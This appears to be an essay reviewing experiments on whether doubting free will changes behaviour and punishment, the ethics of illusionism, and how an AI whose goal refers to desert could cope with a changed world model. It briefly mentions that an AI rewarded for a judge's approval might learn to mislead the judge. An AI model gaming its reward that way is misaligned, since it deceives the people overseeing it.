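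| Participants | Fall in belief after reading against free will | Average score claimed after reading against free will | Average score claimed by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 0.01 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 268 | 0.17 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| 982 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

People who had read arguments against free will claimed slightly lower scores each time, though chance could explain the differences. In Vohs and Schooler's experiments, by contrast, belief fell by more than one standard deviation and cheating rose by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

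In *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022) gathered 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, texts and videos arguing against free will reduced belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and increased belief in determinism by 0.17.

Antisocial behavior, which they took to include prejudice and unwillingness to help, increased by an average of 0.33 standard deviations across 23 experiments. But most of that increase came from the small experiments. A small experiment gives a statistically significant result only if the effect it finds is large, so if researchers publish mainly significant results, the small published experiments will exaggerate the effect. To correct for this, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues estimated what an extremely large experiment would find, and the effect fell to zero. Such corrections are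 rough and can remove a real effect along with the exaggeration. For cheating alone, the uncorrected increase was 0.39 standard deviations, but it came from only eight experiments and wasn't statistically significant.

Smilansky's worry about effort is no better supported. People usually slow down after making a mistake, and in 2013 Davide Rigoni and colleagues reported that people slowed down less after reading the Crick passage. Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people in *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?* (2020). The passage lowered people's belief in free will but had no effect on how much they slowed down. *Automatic or controlled* (2022) likewise reports no substantial effect on people's control over their own thinking.

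Positive results still appear, as in *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo, 2026). Andrade and colleagues asked 88 Venezuelan students whether they would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five. Of the 44 who had read a version of the Crick passage, 33 said they would, compared with 41 of the other 44. If one more student in the Crick group had said yes, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Andrade and colleagues also didn't check whether the passage had changed anyone's belief in free will.

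### Did the texts change what people believe?

Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested how long reading that free will is an illusion weakens people's belief in it. In one experiment, participants still reported weaker belief a week later. But in a further experiment, the researchers made sure that participants didn't connect the later questions with the text, and the lasting effect disappeared. Some of the apparent change in belief may therefore have come from participants guessing what the researchers expected and answering accordingly.

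Tavernier, Wisniewski and Brass (2023), in *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games*, tried to change people's beliefs about free will through experience. Participants drove a delivery car on an imaginary planet, and some participants' cars followed a fixed route whatever keys they pressed. In the first study, this made people less inclined to say that the planet's inhabitants had free will. In the second study, it didn't change their belief in free will in general.

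It is also unclear what the questionnaires measure. Solum and Stephenson (2026), in *Measuring beliefs about free will*, review the Free Will Inventory, a widely used questionnaire from 2014. In its main part, people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with five statements each about free will, determinism, and dualism, the view that people have minds or souls distinct from their bodies. Older questionnaires treated belief in determinism as the opposite of belief in free will, so nobody could score as a compatibilist. According to a chapter in *Surrounding Free Will* (2014), people's scores on the Inventory's three sets of statements were uncorrelated, so the older assumption was probably wrong.

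Solum and Stephenson found no published study of whether people get similar scores when they retake the Inventory, and little evidence on whether the scores predict anything else about them. They also point out that a compatibilist and an incompatibilist could agree with the same statement and mean different things by it.

This last problem is serious for anyone using the experiments to test illusionism. Smilansky wants to protect a libertarian belief, but one of the Inventory's statements is "People always have free will", which doesn't specify the libertarian kind. Another is that people have free will "even when their choices are completely limited by external circumstances", which many firm believers in free will would reject. A lower score could therefore mean that someone has given up a libertarian illusion, or only that they have remembered how much circumstances matter.

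### How large an effect should we expect?

Suppose a text lowers belief in free will by 0.25 standard deviations, the average change on the Free Will Inventory in the meta-analysis. If belief has a correlation of 0.2 with good behavior, and causes that behavior, we should expect behavior to get worse by 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.05 standard deviations. In Vohs and Schooler's arithmetic test, that would be about a quarter of one extra answer out of 20, but they reported more than four.

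To detect an effect of size d, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.05, n is about 6,300 per group, so the experiment would need about 12,600 people. The largest study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues had 491 people per group. At that size, an effect of 0.05 would produce a significant result only about one time in eight.

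Even a correlation of 0.2 may be too high. Genschow measured belief in free will and willingness to help in five studies with a total of 1,467 people, and found correlations of 0.13, 0.07, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.39. In every study, belief in dualism predicted willingness to help better than belief in free will did. In the fifth, belief in determinism also correlated with willingness to help, at 0.61, so some participants may have agreed with whatever they read. With a correlation of 0.13, the average weighted by study size, we would need nearly 15,000 people per group.

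FORRT's *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists Genschow's work as a successful replication of Baumeister's. But Genschow didn't try to change anyone's beliefs, so his results can't show that people become less helpful when they stop believing in free will.

The failed replications are strong evidence against the large effects that Vohs and Schooler reported, but they can't rule out very small ones. Smilansky can also say that reading one page of Crick is a poor test of his prediction, which is about a whole society losing a belief it has always had. No experiment has lowered belief by as much as two standard deviations. If belief fell that far and the correlation of 0.2 still held, behavior would get worse by 0.4 standard deviations, which could matter a great deal.

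There is a little evidence about people who have doubted free will for longer. *Meditation, free-will beliefs, and sentencing attitudes* (Mishra, Prescott and Logan, 2026) compared 30 Indians who had meditated for a decade or more with 30 who had never meditated. The meditators believed less in free will and more in determinism, but described themselves as less aggressive. Meditation, or whatever led them to take it up, could explain their lower reported aggression. Still, they had apparently lived with weak belief in free will without becoming worse, which we would not expect if Smilansky were right.

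### Does doubt make people less punitive?

Skeptics predict that giving up belief in free will has the benefit of making people less eager to punish. Shariff's participants recommended prison sentences about half as long after reading Crick. But across nine experiments in the meta-analysis, reading texts against free will reduced punishment by only 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and correcting for small studies' tendency to exaggerate effects again removed the effect. The professional judges Genschow studied didn't change their sentences either.

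People who believe more strongly in free will tend to favor harsher punishment, and Mishra and colleagues cite recent evidence from Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom. But one common questionnaire counts agreement with "Criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do" as belief in free will, so studies that use it will find some connection with punishment whatever people think about determinism. Clark and colleagues suggest that the influence could also run the other way, with the desire to punish wrongdoers leading people to believe in free will.

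### Who is deceived, and who pays?

Suppose Victor, who stabbed a stranger outside a bar, is in the fifth year of an eight-year sentence. He has been harmless since the third year. In a prison philosophy class, he asks whether he really deserves the years he has left. His teacher, who agrees with Smilansky, could say that Victor knew what he was doing when he stabbed the man, which is true, and leave out the rest. Victor would then go on believing something false that helps keep him in prison.

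If belief in free will does make people behave better, everyone benefits a little. But the harm falls mainly on people like Victor, who suffer for longer because others think they deserve it. They are often poor and had bad luck long before their crimes. Smilansky accepts that punishment is unjust to them in one way, so he has to argue that the illusion's benefits to other people justify the harm to them. Victor could reasonably object that nobody consulted him.

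A general policy of silence would be harder to defend than one teacher's tact. Rawls held that a society's principles should be ones its members can know about and still accept. Illusionism can't meet this condition, because the illusion works only on people who don't know it is one. Bernard Williams used the phrase "Government House utilitarianism" for moral theories of this kind, in which a few people know the real reasons for the rules and everyone else follows them, like the subjects of a colonial governor.

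Smilansky can answer that nobody is running such a policy, because people deceive themselves and he only advises against correcting them. Telling a lie is morally different from not volunteering a painful truth. A doctor needn't lecture a patient recovering from addiction on determinism. But advice to keep quiet can easily become a policy. Vohs and Schooler wrote that if deterministic messages lead to unethical behavior, "identifying approaches for insulating the public against this danger becomes imperative". Insulating the public would require someone to decide what people may read and to hide the reason from them.

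Smilansky has also published his view, which seems at odds with protecting the illusion. Either his books put the illusion at risk, or it can survive them and probably doesn't need much protection from other philosophers. He could say that few people read philosophy, and that a campaign in schools and newspapers would be far more dangerous. That would be a reason to oppose such a campaign, but not to oppose skeptics who write books as he does.

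### Nadelhoffer's case for telling people

In a 2011 essay, Nadelhoffer defended the opposite view, which he called disillusionism. He argued that if people don't have the free will they think they have, we should tell them. He expected this to make them less attached to retribution and less inclined to believe that people generally get what they deserve. Someone who believes that may blame the poor for their poverty as well as prisoners for their crimes.

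Smilansky replies that people who gave up retribution, as Nadelhoffer wants, might also stop caring whether a person acted deliberately or was innocent, because they would hear only that nobody is responsible for anything. If the truth turned out to be harmful, we couldn't make people forget it. We can make prisons more humane without taking that risk, by pointing out that long sentences are expensive and often do little for public safety.

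Smilansky is right that people may misunderstand. In the meta-analysis, texts against free will also made people somewhat more fatalistic, and reduced belief in dualism at least as much as belief in free will. But the risk of misunderstanding is a reason to explain the truth better. People can learn that their decisions both have causes and make a difference. Researchers could test whether adding the second point prevents the fatalism.

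Nadelhoffer's hopes have no better experimental support than Smilansky's fears. If belief in free will has little effect on honesty or punishment, telling people the truth will probably do less harm than Smilansky predicts and less good than Nadelhoffer hopes. But Smilansky's position needs stronger evidence, because anyone who wants to leave people with a false belief about why the state is hurting them owes them a very good reason. A possible loss of honesty that nobody has been able to measure is not good enough. Victor's teacher can tell him that she doubts he deserves those last three years, and that what he decides about drinking will still affect whether he hurts anyone again.

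## What should an AI that values desert do if its world model has no libertarian agency?

Victor's teacher stopped believing in libertarian free will and then had to work out what to think about his sentence. An AI system could face a similar problem if its programmers gave it a goal defined in terms of desert. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goal may be defined in terms of things in that model. If the agent switches to a better model that lacks those things, the goal no longer determines which outcomes it should prefer.

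De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear at all.

Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its world model changes. De Blanc rejects this because we care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy for that. For example, an AI rewarded whenever a judge approved its sentences might learn to mislead the judge.

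### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state.

De Blanc translates the goal by looking for a map, φ, that gives the probability that each state in the new model corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by these probabilities. The map must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called.

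A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from the old model to the new one. A computer program searches for the pair of maps that lets each model predict the other best. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with what the new model predicts. It then does the same in the opposite direction, and also compares the observations that the models predict. De Blanc measures the errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

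D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability that a model gives to an outcome and q is the probability that the translated prediction gives to it.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and has the goal of standing at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program. The third column shows the values for de Blanc's goal, and the last column shows what the same map would give for a different goal, standing on the third of the four old squares.

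| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as we would expect. That square is easy to match between the two models because it is the only one in each where the agent sees that it is at the right end.

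De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models of this kind, and large models would require too much computation. Even for the corridor, the program found several different maps that no small change would improve. De Blanc also leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the new model is continuous.

### Rescuing warmth

*Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, starts from what we should value rather than from the structure of models. It imagines people who value heat for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic ingredient called heat, or they could decide that "valuable things can be made out of parts" and value the moving particles as they valued heat. The article recommends the second response as a default that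 other considerations can override, and lists moral responsibility among the things we might rescue this way.

A rescue doesn't have to preserve every theory people had. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. After learning the truth, they should go back to their original feelings about warmth and connect those to the motion of particles, rather than find the most similar fluid and value that. Arbital applies the same reasoning to the belief that God's commands make things right, much as Vargas does with the man who loses his faith.

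We could treat libertarian free will like caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat. On this view, people felt resentment and gratitude first, and philosophers later explained those feelings by undetermined choices. We could then drop that explanation and tie the feelings to people's ability to respond to reasons. But if Galen Strawson is right that resentment already includes a belief in true responsibility, there was no earlier form of it without that belief.

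The comparison with heat also makes the rescue look easier than it is. Moving particles melt ice and do everything else that heat was supposed to do. But compatibilists and skeptics disagree about whether people's responsiveness to reasons can justify hurting them, as desert was supposed to. A mistake about desert could lead us to hurt offenders without justification, while a mistake about heat would hurt nobody. That risk is a good reason to override Arbital's default here.

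### Three offenders and one rule

Neither de Blanc nor Arbital works through an example about desert, so the one below is invented. Suppose a court uses an AI to decide penalties, and the AI's programmers gave it the rule "harm people only if they deserve it". In its first model of the world, people deserved harm if they made a libertarian free choice to do wrong. In its new model, people deliberate and respond to reasons but make no libertarian choices.

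We use "harm" to mean retributive harm. Otherwise, if nobody deserves harm, the rule would also forbid the AI from detaining a man about to kill someone. A separate rule would have to cover harm done to protect people.

- Omar spends a month planning to burn down a rival's empty shop, and does it. He would have stopped if he had thought the police were watching.
- Petra wakes from surgery in a delirium, believes that a nurse is strangling her, and breaks the nurse's jaw.
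- Frank, who is 75, confesses that he stole $5,000 from an employer when he was 25. He knew at the time that it was wrong.

Under retention, offenders deserve harm if they did wrong while able to respond to reasons. A compatibilist would add that "deserve" always meant this, which is easier to defend under some conventions about reference than others. Under revision, offenders deserve harm if the norms of a useful practice call for it, as in Vargas's theory. We will suppose that the most useful norms set a time limit for thefts, because courts can't judge very old cases reliably. Under elimination, nobody deserves harm.

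| Offender | Retention | Revision | Elimination | The whole rule deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | May harm him | May harm him, as far as the norms allow | May not harm him | Nothing forbids harming him |
| Petra | May not harm her | May not harm her | May not harm her | Nothing forbids harming her |
| Frank | May harm him | May not harm him | May not harm him | Nothing forbids harming him |

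The last column shows the risk of eliminating desert carelessly. Suppose the programmers had written "do not harm those who do not deserve harm". This is logically equivalent to the original rule, so it protects everybody if nobody deserves harm. But a programmer might conclude that desert doesn't exist and delete every part of the goal that mentions it, including the only protection for Petra.

We can see the difference by writing the rule as a penalty in the AI's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes:

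penalty = 100 × h × (1 − d)

Here h is 1 if the AI harms someone and 0 if it doesn't, and d is 1 if that person deserves it and 0 if not. Elimination sets d to 0 for everyone, so the AI loses 100 points for harming anyone. Deleting the formula removes that penalty. Smilansky fears that people would make a similar mistake about innocence.

The AI might also be unsure which view is right. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to the view that Omar deserves harm, the expected penalty for harming him is 40 points, and any other aim worth more than 40 would outweigh it. Under Caruso's demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt, the AI would instead have to set d to 0 until it was nearly certain that he deserves harm.

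### Why a good match between models is not enough

De Blanc's method would probably lead the AI to retention. The old model explained Omar's behavior by a free choice, and the new one explains it by deliberation. Both predict that he would hide the gasoline, stop if he saw the police, and be able to explain himself afterwards. A program that looks for similar predictions would therefore match free choice with deliberation.

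But a match between predictions can't show that deliberation is enough for basic desert. The program finds φ without using the utility function, so it can't take account of why the programmers cared about free choice. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI that learns human values will need to represent why we value an outcome, not only that we value it.

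The formula for D also biases the method against elimination, though de Blanc doesn't discuss this. Suppose the old model gives some probability to a person entering the state "deserves harm", and φ matches nothing in the new model to that state. Then p is above zero and q is zero, so the error is infinite. The program will therefore always choose a map that counts some new state as at least partly "deserves harm". Similarly, if the old model had included witches, understood as women who made pacts with the devil, the program would have counted someone in the new model as a witch.

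Making an AI's world model more accurate wouldn't settle whether the AI should retain or revise its concept of desert. Two AIs could have the same new model and make the same predictions about Frank, but one could count him as deserving harm and the other not, because they disagree about which facts matter to desert.

Perhaps the AI could learn the answer from people. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study what an AI can infer from human feedback. They assume that people judge an outcome by adding up the value of the features they believe it has. They prove that even if the AI knows exactly what people believe, it may be unable to determine some of their values from their feedback.

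This would happen with desert if people believed that every offender had either both reasons-responsiveness and ultimate sourcehood or neither. Suppose they rate punishing an offender with both at 10 and punishing an offender with neither at 0. The AI learns that the two features are worth 10 together, but not how to divide the 10 between them. In the new model Omar has only reasons-responsiveness, so punishing him could be worth 10, 0, or something else. To find out, the AI would need people's judgments about offenders who have only one of the features. Surveys about Universe A asked for such judgments, and people's answers varied with the question they were asked.

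### Asking language models

Programmers might instead let the AI judge for itself. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* reports an experiment in which language models answered questions about free will and determinism. The models understood the deterministic stories better than human participants did, but their answers depended heavily on the framing and order of the questions. The paper concludes that such models aren't yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions.

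Inarimori (2025), in *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, also tested several models on tasks from this research. Inarimori thinks an AI's intuitions could be worth more than ours if it were free of our biases and misunderstandings, but concludes that ordinary people's intuitions should count most in the debate about free will.

Understanding determinism better wouldn't necessarily make people's answers less compatibilist. *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* reports that among people who passed three tests of their understanding of determinism, more than half attributed free will to a person in a deterministic story and about 80 percent held that person morally responsible.

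An AI could also settle the matter by definition without anyone noticing. A sample output in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) defines compatibilist free will as responding to reasons without external compulsion, and concludes that people exercise it when they veto a movement. If a court's AI adopted that definition and applied it to desert, it would have chosen retention without giving any reason to think Omar should suffer.

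Consulting several models may not help much. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that when the philosopher David Freeborn gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to various models, they often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn is cautious about calling their answers beliefs, partly because a model may change its answers when pressed in conversation.

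The most detailed recent evidence, on responsibility in medicine, comes from *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which compares the answers of 12 language models with earlier human answers. It tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In its stories, two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health, for example by drinking heavily. The models rated his responsibility for this behavior at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42.

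The models then made very different decisions from people. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 percent of people chose the patient who had not harmed his health. Models using extended reasoning chose him 9.4 percent of the time, and the others 24.7 percent. Most of the models nearly always preferred to decide at random. They also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide by the patients' past behavior, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

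Hosseini and colleagues read some of the reasoning the models produced before answering. When a model rated the drinker highly responsible but still chose at random, it usually acknowledged his responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

These results show that a model can agree with people about who is responsible and still disagree about what should happen to that person. A court that wanted to know how its AI applied "harm people only if they deserve it" would therefore have to test the penalties the AI chose for people like Omar, Petra and Frank, as well as its opinions about their responsibility. We can't infer from the results what the models would do with Omar, because the stories don't describe the drinking as determined and losing a kidney to another patient isn't a punishment.
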